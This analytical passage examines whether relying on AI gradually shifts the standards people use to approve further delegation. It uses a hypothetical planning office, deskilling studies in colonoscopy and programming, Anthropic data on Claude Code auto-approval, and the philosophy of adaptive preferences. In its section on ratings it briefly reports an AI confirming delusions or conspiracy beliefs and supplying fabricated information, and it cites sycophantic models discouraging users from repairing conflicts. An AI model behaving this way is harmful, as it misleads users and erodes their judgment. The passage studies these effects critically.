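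The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn. When Lambiotte doubles that speed, the threshold rises to 0.49, so going back becomes easier. How fast people forget doesn't affect this threshold, but faster forgetting means fewer AI users are needed to tip a population into dependence.

A temporary advantage can leave people relying on AI after it ends. In a version of the model where people occasionally pick a way of working at random, Lambiotte raises the benefit b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while and then restores it. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, roughly 16 weeks at the higher benefit are enough for the population to keep relying on AI after b returns to 0.6. A council could get stuck relying on AI in the same way after a cheap trial period.

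Who has the remaining skill also matters. In one set of simulations, skill among people who still worked alone had about three times as much influence on whether the population went back as the same amount of skill among AI users, whose skill was fading. A few officers who go on deciding cases may therefore do more to keep D0 available than a larger number who used to decide them.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds that skill loss can lock a population into widespread use of AI. These models show that an office could become stuck using AI without anyone's standard changing, but they don't measure how quickly planning officers lose their skill.

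### New people in the same office

An office's verdict can change through staff turnover, even if no officer changes their mind. Suppose that eight of ten officers prefer D0 to D3 and the other two prefer D3. Over the next decade, six of the eight retire, and their replacements, who have only ever worked in D2, prefer D3. If the four remaining officers keep their preferences, the office's vote goes from 8–2 against D3 to 8–2 in favour.

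Turnover may also be selective. People who enjoy deciding contested cases have a reason to leave an office where software decides most of them, and a job reviewing samples will attract different applicants. A steady change in opinion within the office is therefore weak evidence that working with AI changed anyone's mind.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a well-known case of this in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took as normal the stocks it found at the start of its career and measured later losses from there. When a generation retired, its successors no longer counted the losses it had seen. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome", and conservation researchers now use the term for environmental change in general.

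*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, perceive the environment. Of the 64 results that pointed clearly one way, 55 showed older people with higher baselines, meaning they remembered a richer environment or reported more change. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources such as fish, appearing in 22 of 23 results. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers counted over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest fishers.

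The review is weaker evidence about standards than the count suggests. Every study compared age groups at a single time, so none tracked a baseline as it changed. Older people may misremember the past, and researchers who found no difference may not have published their results. Many of the studies also asked people how much change they had noticed. A young fisher may report less change because they have seen less, without having a lower standard for what the sea should be like.

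Professionals may be less prone to the problem. When researchers interviewed 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, experience made no significant difference to their estimates of current or past numbers or to the targets they favoured.

Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a district of Harbin in China where nature declined and then partly recovered. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. They compared 1,018 people's answers with official records and found that most people judged the trends correctly. Length of experience with the place predicted how much people knew, but age did not. People who had lived in the old town or often visited it knew less about present conditions in the new one. The planning office might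 have the same problem, since a retired officer may be the best source on D0 but a poor one on D3.

Baselines in the planning office would probably move in both directions, as newcomers would expect faster answers than E0 did but less attention from a person. Written files would only partly help them see what has gone. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* finds signs of the same drift in historical climate records by comparing them with natural evidence. Chroniclers noted what was unusual for their own time and left out what seemed normal. An officer at D0 is similarly unlikely to have written down that a person read every application.

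### Response shift

Medical researchers ran into a similar problem when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or even improving quality of life. They call the effect "response shift". In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to 1976 research on organisational change and the term to a 1979 education study. Participants in that study rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less so, yet said in interviews that the course had helped. George Howard and colleagues suggested that they had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

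Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz later distinguished three forms of response shift. One of these, recalibration, is a change in the scale a person uses. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the more severe pain of a kidney stone. An applicant who used to call six weeks quick and now calls it slow has recalibrated.

Reprioritisation is a change in how much the different parts of something matter to a person. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, friendships may come to matter more to a person's quality of life than physical ability does. In the planning office, preferences change in this way when officers who once put personal judgment first come to put consistency or speed first.

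Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person understands the thing being evaluated to be. After depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health. An officer at D0 who says that "a person is responsible for this decision" means that a person made it. By D3, the same words may mean that a person will hear an appeal. E0 and E3 could both answer yes when asked whether people are still responsible for planning decisions, but be describing different roles. A survey that repeated this question every year would miss the change.

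In practice these forms may be hard to separate. *Response shifting*, which brings together 14 qualitative health studies, found that reprioritisation and reconceptualisation commonly occurred together. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* treats the forms as accounts of how a response shift happens, and leaves why it happens to other theories. For example, an officer might recalibrate because they have learned what good service looks like, or merely because they have got used to the software.

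Vanier and colleagues define response shift more narrowly, as a change in people's answers that a change in the thing measured does not fully explain. This definition helps classify the cases that the three labels leave out. Decay of the alternative is not response shift, because the officers' unaided work really has got worse. When reviewers lose the skill to check, the recorded error rate changes without a matching change in the software, but the reviewers still mean the same thing by an error. Replacement is not response shift either, because the difference is between two groups of people rather than within one.

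### How far to trust a later approval

If the alternative has decayed, E1's approval of the next step can be entirely correct, and E0 would approve it too. But that approval is not evidence that the whole path was good. To judge that, the office has to compare D2 with D0 as it was when the officers were still in practice. To decide whether to go back, it also has to consider what retraining them would take.

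If the officers have lost the skill to check, their approval is weak evidence of accuracy, and adding reviewers with the same background won't help much. The office can measure the problem by planting known errors in the sample. If reviewers find four out of ten of these, a recorded error rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 10%. The officers may still be good judges of whether applicants get their answers sooner.

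If expectations have changed, an office shouldn't compare this year's satisfaction scores with scores from five years ago. It could have officers rescore some old, unchanged cases, much as *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did with research ideas. It could also ask the officers whether they would still vote for D2 if the neighbouring councils were as slow as their own.

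Newcomers may approve of D3 partly because they don't know what they are giving up. To test this, an office could have them decide cases by hand for six months. If they then turn against D3, their earlier approval was partly due to inexperience. If they know D0 well and still prefer D3, they probably want different things than E0 does.

Testing for accuracy doesn't help when preferences have changed, because E2 may understand exactly what D3 involves and want it. E2's approval is then good evidence of what E2 wants, but it doesn't show that E2's wishes should outweigh E0's.

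Lack of practice can make D2 the better choice while also making the officers less able to tell that it is. The office may then be right to take the next step but have no good way of finding out whether it is right.

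## Evidence that reliance on AI changes those who judge it

The earlier figures for how many errors officers catch when they are in and out of practice were invented. Measured figures come mostly from medicine and programming, where researchers can switch the AI off and see how well people work without it. Evidence on how people supervise and rate AI comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can observe its own customers but has a commercial interest in what they do.

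### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors' unaided work changed after they began using AI. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it was used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed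 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Procedures | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before the software arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, after it arrived | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

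The last row matters for anyone deciding whether to delegate more. A centre that looked only at the later months would see 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and would have good reason to use the software every day. But the doctors' results with the software were no better than their own earlier results without it, and perhaps worse, though that difference could be due to chance. The planning office whose officers fell out of practice had the same problem, since it compared each new step in delegation with unaided work that had got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may overstate the software's benefit because the doctors in the unaided group were using AI on other days.

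The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 procedures before the software was introduced and 1,382 after, and the later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The biggest falls came in the two centres with the best rates at the start, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as they had before.

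If the fall is real, the doctors probably didn't lose knowledge. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. The same could happen in a planning office, where officers could still recognise a bad decision but check less carefully for one.

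Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the differing results do not come from competing research groups. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

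| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline could therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. That would help an office that wants to return to D0, but would do little for one that stays in D2 and relies on its officers to catch errors.

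*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. A single centre put the software in half of its examination rooms and recorded procedures in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. AI remained in use throughout, as in Poland, yet detection without it did not decline among the 4,712 patients analysed. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But doctors may get better for other reasons over three years, which could hide a decline caused by using AI.

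The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they hadn't come to rely on it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a distracted doctor seems most likely to miss.

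*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only the Polish study, so whether AI makes experienced professionals worse at unaided work is still an open question. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is not an established rate of skill loss and can't be assumed to apply to other jobs.

### People who are still learning

The evidence is stronger for people who never had the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 software developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a programming library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

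In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code. People need that skill to supervise an AI system that writes code.

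Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. Another four started with a question or two and eventually handed over all the coding. They also took 22 minutes but scored only 35%.

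These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show what anyone would know a year later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, in a chat window. Anthropic expects agents that do the whole job to have a larger effect on learning.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Participants asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Because participants chose whether to ask, this is weaker evidence of causation than the quiz scores of two randomised groups.

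Outside the laboratory, the relationship between AI use and learning depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025 and measures a pattern in their practice records that may reflect AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for major international contests. The study attributes this difference to selection, because the people who qualify are those who use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it.

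For the planning office, these results make the newest officers the main concern. An officer who spent ten years deciding permits in D0 may keep most of that skill in D1, but one who joins in D1 and edits the software's drafts may never acquire it. The office would then gradually lose its ability to check the software as experienced officers retire, even if nobody's skills decline.

### Letting an agent work unchecked

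Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, it needs the user's approval before each action. Users can instead turn on auto-approval and interrupt if something looks wrong. This resembles the planning office's move from D1 to D2, in which officers stop signing every decision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users use full auto-approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of the agent's work, while more experienced users interrupt in around 9%.

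Users may be auto-approving more because their standards have changed. Someone who once wanted to see every command may come to find the requests annoying, much as the planning officers came to see a signature on a loft conversion as a pointless delay. But auto-approval would also rise if users kept the same standards and learned that the agent seldom makes serious mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that growing trust in AI is justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent gets better, a person with a fixed standard should check it less. The success rates are less certain, however, because Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

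Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when needed, which would explain why they both auto-approve and interrupt more often. The default settings may also explain part of the change, since new users start with manual approval and have to find out that they can turn it off.

The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users became more vigilant. Users who review each action before it runs can stop a bad one by refusing permission. With auto-approval on, they can only stop it by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users were catching fewer mistakes overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of cases, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same figures and wrote in a heading that experienced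 users don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic treats fewer interventions by its staff as a good sign, and more interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, because the agent was improving in the first case and the style of supervision was changing in the second. But if oversight can be healthy whether people step in more or less, the intervention rate alone can't show whether it is. Judging that also requires the number of bad actions users let through, which is missing.

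The figures may also reflect who keeps using the product. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 had used it very heavily. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have left long before reaching 750 sessions. In that case the average would rise with experience even if no individual became more willing to auto-approve.

Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can run a program and see whether it works. A bad planning decision, by contrast, may look just like a good one until the extension is built. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or take a different form where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

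Experience can also make people delegate less. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp detection software. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors kept searching for polyps themselves and learned which alerts to ignore. Most late-career doctors stopped using the software because false alarms distracted them and it rarely showed them a polyp they had missed. Several tried it again every few months and reached the same conclusion.

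Those late-career doctors are a small group, but they count against any claim that using AI steadily lowers people's standards. They used the software, judged it by what they could do without it, and switched it off. Their younger colleagues had less to compare it with. If planning offices show the same difference, the people most likely to refuse the next step of delegation are also the closest to retirement.

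### Ratings in the moment and afterwards

In the planning story, people approve each step when it is proposed. *Who's in Charge?* gives some idea of how far such approval can be trusted. It studies "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By its definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

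A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. That creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

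An AI classifier rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. For beliefs, a case is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. For value judgments, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, and for actions, if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. The table combines these results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the research.

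| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but mild ones occur in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

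Users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative, sent the message, and then said that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. They seem to have changed their minds, and these distorted actions received low ratings. But the researchers partly identified these cases by looking for regret, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. The low ratings therefore don't show how often people who act on such advice come to dislike it.

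It does show that people can welcome help and soon afterwards judge it by a standard that the help did not change. People who regretted a message still knew how they would have wanted to sound. An office whose standards had not changed would likewise notice its mistake, and might reverse it if it still could.

Distorted beliefs are closer to what the thesis describes. Users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory, and in some cases had ended relationships or lost money because of it, mostly kept believing it and rated the conversations well. The conversations had altered the judgment behind those ratings. These cases are extreme, and they involve changes in factual beliefs rather than preferences. Still, they show that asking people whether they are satisfied can fail to reveal such a change when it is greatest.

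The types also develop differently. In most conversations with potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew as users built each new claim on the last one Claude had confirmed. Users who handed over value judgments or actions usually came back for help with one decision after another, but mostly did not hand over more consequential ones within the same conversation, though a substantial number of the conversations about actions did escalate.

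The researchers can't tell whether this happens over months, because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They did find that moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where it was already highest. The data can't separate several possible explanations for this increase. People may have become more willing to rely on Claude, the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving these conversations as a larger share of the total.

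The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The users' own ratings are limited too, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that sent the question back to them. They may have liked getting a direct answer, whether or not it put their judgment at risk.

Ratings can in turn affect the AI, because developers have long used human feedback to train their models. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and guides training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. In this test, at least, the training signal pushed Claude neither towards nor away from what users had rated highly.

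### Opinions

AI systems might also change people's standards by gradually influencing their opinions without their noticing. There is some evidence that they can influence how people see a dispute. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Who's in Charge?*, found that talking to a sycophantic AI model, one that tends to agree with its user, made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone else.

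That finding doesn't show that small shifts add up over months or years, as they would have to for opinion to change slowly and unnoticed. It also doesn't suggest a push towards more delegation. In a planning office, a sycophantic assistant might just make officers surer of whatever they already thought about the next step in delegation, for or against.

The thesis about delegation doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. The planning officers change through their daily work.

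AI can also change what an office puts on record without changing what its officers think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), whom *Who's in Charge?* also cites, found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in the text. An officer who lightly edits the software's reports may keep the same views on loft conversions while the files come to reflect the views in the software's drafts. New officers who learn the job from those files would then start with different views from their predecessors.

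### Links that nobody has tested

The thesis holds only if three things are true of the same people: living with one stage of delegation changes their standard, the changed standard leads them to approve the next stage, and they would have refused the final stage by their original standard.

The best evidence on the first of these concerns skill. Beginners who let AI do the work learn less, at least in the short run, while the evidence on experts is divided. The clearest result on expectations is that people judged unchanged AI systems more harshly over time. Their standards shifted towards demanding more from AI, which would by itself make people slower to delegate. The evidence on preferences is thinnest. None of these studies asked people whether they wanted a human to make a decision, then asked them again after they had lived with AI for a few years.

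The Claude Code data are relevant to the second link because people approve more freely as they gain experience, but the data don't show whether a changed standard is the reason. There is no direct evidence on the third link, because nobody recorded what the users would have said at the start about the way they work now.

Changes in people's standards are hard to measure partly because of how researchers collect data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of everyday AI use, while usage records have the scale but don't show whether anyone is learning. Research on standards has the same problem, since Anthropic can see what millions of people approve but not what they would have approved a year earlier.

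A test of the thesis would have to ask one group of people about every stage of delegation at the outset, then repeat the questions after they had experienced each one. The Norwegian trial comes closest to this design because it followed the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI, but it measured how many polyps they found rather than which way of working they preferred. The Codeforces records cover a long enough period and more than enough people, but they only show how people practised and performed, and include no judgments about how much of the work AI should do.

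## Adaptive preferences: when being content is weak evidence

Suppose a study did follow the planning officers from D0 to D3, and at the end they said they were happy with D3. Someone would still have to decide how much that answer is worth. Philosophers have argued about this question mostly in cases of poverty and oppression, where people have little and say they want no more. They call a preference adaptive if a lack of alternatives has shaped it in a way that casts doubt on its authority. (Von Weizsäcker's economic sense of the word carries no such suspicion.)

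### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) starts from a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since it doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach.

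Elster describes adaptation as a process that happens "behind my back", without a conscious decision. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, so people come to want less. The process tends to overshoot, and they end up wanting less than they could get.

Someone who misses a promotion might decide that their superiors fear their ability. This is wishful thinking, because it gets the facts wrong. They might instead decide that the top job isn't worth having. This is sour grapes, because it changes how they value the job. Or they might notice their frustration, understand it, and set out to enjoy the free time that the lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it, because the person chooses to change.

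Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. Subjects come to want little because constant frustration would be unbearable for them. Their rulers benefit, but that benefit doesn't explain the adaptation. Similarly, a software supplier may profit from planning officers' contentment without having caused it.

The line between adaptation and character planning is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that adaptation can't be bad merely for being unconscious, since people form most of their preferences that way, including the desire for food. Acting on a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer, isn't enough to make a change character planning either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't, because she wants to be obedient.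 Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to the few options open to her.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that what actually explains the preference would stop explaining it if the person knew about it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film. A viewer who learns why they want ice cream will either find another reason to want it or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't think "I find these sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason.

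An office could try this by telling its staff, "You may prefer D3 because you can no longer do the work of D0." An officer who likes D3 for its speed can admit to being out of practice and still prefer it, while another officer's preference might weaken. But the test is lenient, because people are good at finding new reasons. If a preference survives, the officer has some reason for it now, but may have had none before being asked.

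### Giving the options back

Elster tells adaptation from learning by undoing the change. In his example, a farm labourer doesn't want to move to the city, but moves and comes to prefer it. The labourer may have learned what city life is like, or may have just got used to it and given up on the countryside. If the labourer is sent back, a preference that came from learning should survive, while an adapted one should reverse.

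If the preference reverses each time the labourer moves, it can't help decide where the labourer should live. Elster thinks there would then be no reason to consider preferences at all, at least in a theory based only on how people rank their options.

In the planning office, the test would be to have officers decide cases by hand for a while, the same exercise that could show whether newcomers know what they are giving up. If longer-serving officers came to share E0's view during that time, their contentment with D3 would look like adaptation. Elster concedes that the test can mislead, since an addiction can also persist after a return to the old situation.

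The labourer presumably still knows how to farm, but the planning officers would return to D0 as near-beginners. If they hated it after a month, the reason might be their lack of practice, so the trial would have to run until their skills came back. If nobody remained who could train them, the office couldn't run the trial at all.

As a second check, Elster tentatively suggests comparing a person's rankings before and after their options change. Losing an option might reasonably turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a preference. A fox that gives up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if it preferred raspberries before. In another example, a free civilian would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, the same person might come to prefer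 being a guard even to being free. Someone with real Stoic self-mastery would instead come to rank being a prisoner and being free equally, and both above being a guard.

The invented scores for the planning office look suspicious by this standard. D0 scored well above D3 under E0, but D3 scores above D0 by an even wider margin under E3. Officers who had deliberately come to accept D3 might rate it as highly as D0, but they would have no need to rate it so much higher. The reversal counts against E3 only if losing D0 caused it. If the officers learned that the software decides cases better than people do, we would expect a complete reversal.

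### Deprivation and contentment

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's sour grapes as one form of a wider phenomenon, in which people feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both use the wider idea to argue against measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are.

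Sen argues that people in lasting deprivation can't grieve all the time, so they learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with almost half of the widowers. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as something they could change.

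People can also become less satisfied as their prospects improve. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a study of the US military, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Good prospects may have raised excessive hopes or, as Elster suggests, freed soldiers from sour grapes, so that they again wanted the promotions they had earlier dismissed. Rising complaints at a planning office could therefore mean that staff and applicants have noticed that something better is possible.

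Sen and Nussbaum judge whether people are badly off by what they are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can eat enough and stay healthy, rather than inferring it from their contentment. This judgment is relatively easy with malnutrition, because hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. It is much harder with D3, because E0 and E3 differ on whether a person needs to decide a contested permit.

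The philosopher Serene Khader makes this dependence explicit. In her account, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up given better conditions and a chance to think it over. She resists the idea that people with such preferences lack autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may have thought carefully about how to keep her place in a household she can't afford to leave. Outsiders who treat her as unable to decide for herself are likely to misunderstand what she needs, so Khader wants them to work out with her what should change.

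By Khader's standard, most of what happens in the planning office is not a worrying adaptation, because signing loft conversions is hardly part of basic flourishing. Having some say over the place where one lives is a better candidate, and so is the influence over the economy and the state that people lose in the gradual disempowerment scenario. In every case, though, judging that people have lost something valuable requires a standard other than adaptation itself. On Khader's view, it would also be a mistake to dismiss the officers as dupes, since they may have good reasons for approving D3 given their staff and budget.

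### In defence of adapted preferences

Everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances to some extent. People tend to like the food they grew up with and want careers that are open to them, and few people would say that all these preferences should be distrusted. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that look like sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He separates these from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. That endorsement gives the person a reason to act on the preference, though other reasons may outweigh it.

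Bruckner admits that the notion of reflection needs more work. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know everything about the alternatives would be too demanding. This difficulty is serious for officers in D3, because those who joined after D0 ended have only a description of it to reflect on, and everyone in the office reflects using the standard they acquired in D3.

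Still, Bruckner's argument is a good answer to anyone who says the officers of D3 should act against their own preferences because those preferences are adapted. If the officers have thought about it and want to keep D3, that is a reason to keep it. But the thesis about delegation concerns whether their approval is evidence that the path from D0 was good. An officer can be right to act on a preference even if the preference is not evidence that acquiring it was good.

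The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo separates these questions by asking when in a person's life the assessment is made. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one time and unobjectionable when judged from another. Once an experience has changed people deeply, getting what they now want may be better for them than getting what they would have wanted without it. But their earlier selves could still object to the change if a different one would have left them better off.

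In the office, then, E3 may be well served by D3 and might gain nothing from a return to D0. E0 could still have had good reason to object to becoming E3, if stopping at D1 would have left the officers better off. Both claims can be true without either evaluator being confused. But the claim about E0 requires a difficult comparison between how well the officers would have done in two futures that would have given them different preferences.

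### Does the fox belong in the planning office?

Elster's fox decides that the grapes are sour because it can't reach them. Early delegation usually adds an option without removing any. When the drafting tool arrives in D1, the officers can still write a report themselves and can now also ask for a draft, so they have no unavailable option to devalue.

Elster gives a more exact test in a discussion of freedom. If people want to do something and know they are free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped the want. Someone may have manipulated them, or they may be lazy, but they aren't like the fox. An officer in D1 who chooses the draft, but could write a report from scratch on any day, passes this test. So do the Claude Code users who let the agent work without approval, as long as they know they can go back to approving each action.

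The officers of D0 fit the fox better in some ways. They formed their attachment to human decisions when no software could decide a permit, and they may have learned to value a chore they couldn't avoid. Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution makes this possibility hard to dismiss. He imagines people whose old wants would lead them to choose pre-industrial life. Once industry arrives, they prefer it and want still more of it, although they are less satisfied than before. This closely resembles stepwise approval. Yet Elster thinks the change could be progress, because it could free people from wants that had shrunk to fit a narrow life. He denies that the smallest loss of satisfaction must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy.

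The freedom test also applies to E0. An officer's praise for hand-decided permits in 1990 would be weak evidence, since there was no other kind. But if an officer is offered a working version of D3, knows how accurate it is and turns it down, lack of choice doesn't explain that preference.

Options narrow later on the path. In D2, a council may formally allow its officers to decide a routine case by hand, but they are out of practice, the deadline assumes that they use the software, and nobody has time. Elster sets aside the question of how formal freedom relates to real ability, but it matters here. If only formal permission counts, the officers are still free and their contentment is not suspect. If they also need the skill and the time, D0 is already out of reach, like the grapes in the fable. By D3 it is out of reach on either reading.

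Sour grapes makes people content with what they have, so it could explain why officers in D2 don't want to go back to D0, but not why they want to go on to D3. Elster describes someone who approves one change after another, but that person has the opposite trait, which he calls counteradaptive preferences. People with this trait want whatever they lack, like someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London.

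In Elster's example, which he takes from von Weizsäcker, a person holds two goods and always wants more of the scarcer one. The person starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half units of the other. Each trade increases the scarcer good by half and cuts the other by two thirds. Each trade looks like an improvement by the preferences the last one produced, yet after three trades the person's total has fallen from 2 units to 5/8. In the planning office, however, this trait would lead officers to reverse the delegation, because they would start to miss human judgment as it became rare.

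Overshooting might fill the gap. Officers who have lost their routine cases could ease the loss by deciding that human judgment never added much to a loft conversion. If they overshoot, they may decide that it adds little to contested cases too. Human judgment in hard cases would then lose its best defenders, and E2 would approve D3. This mechanism is possible, but there is no evidence for it yet. A survey would support it if officers' opinion of human judgment in hard cases fell soon after the software took over the routine cases, before the software had shown that it could handle hard ones.

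### Resignation, habit and convenience

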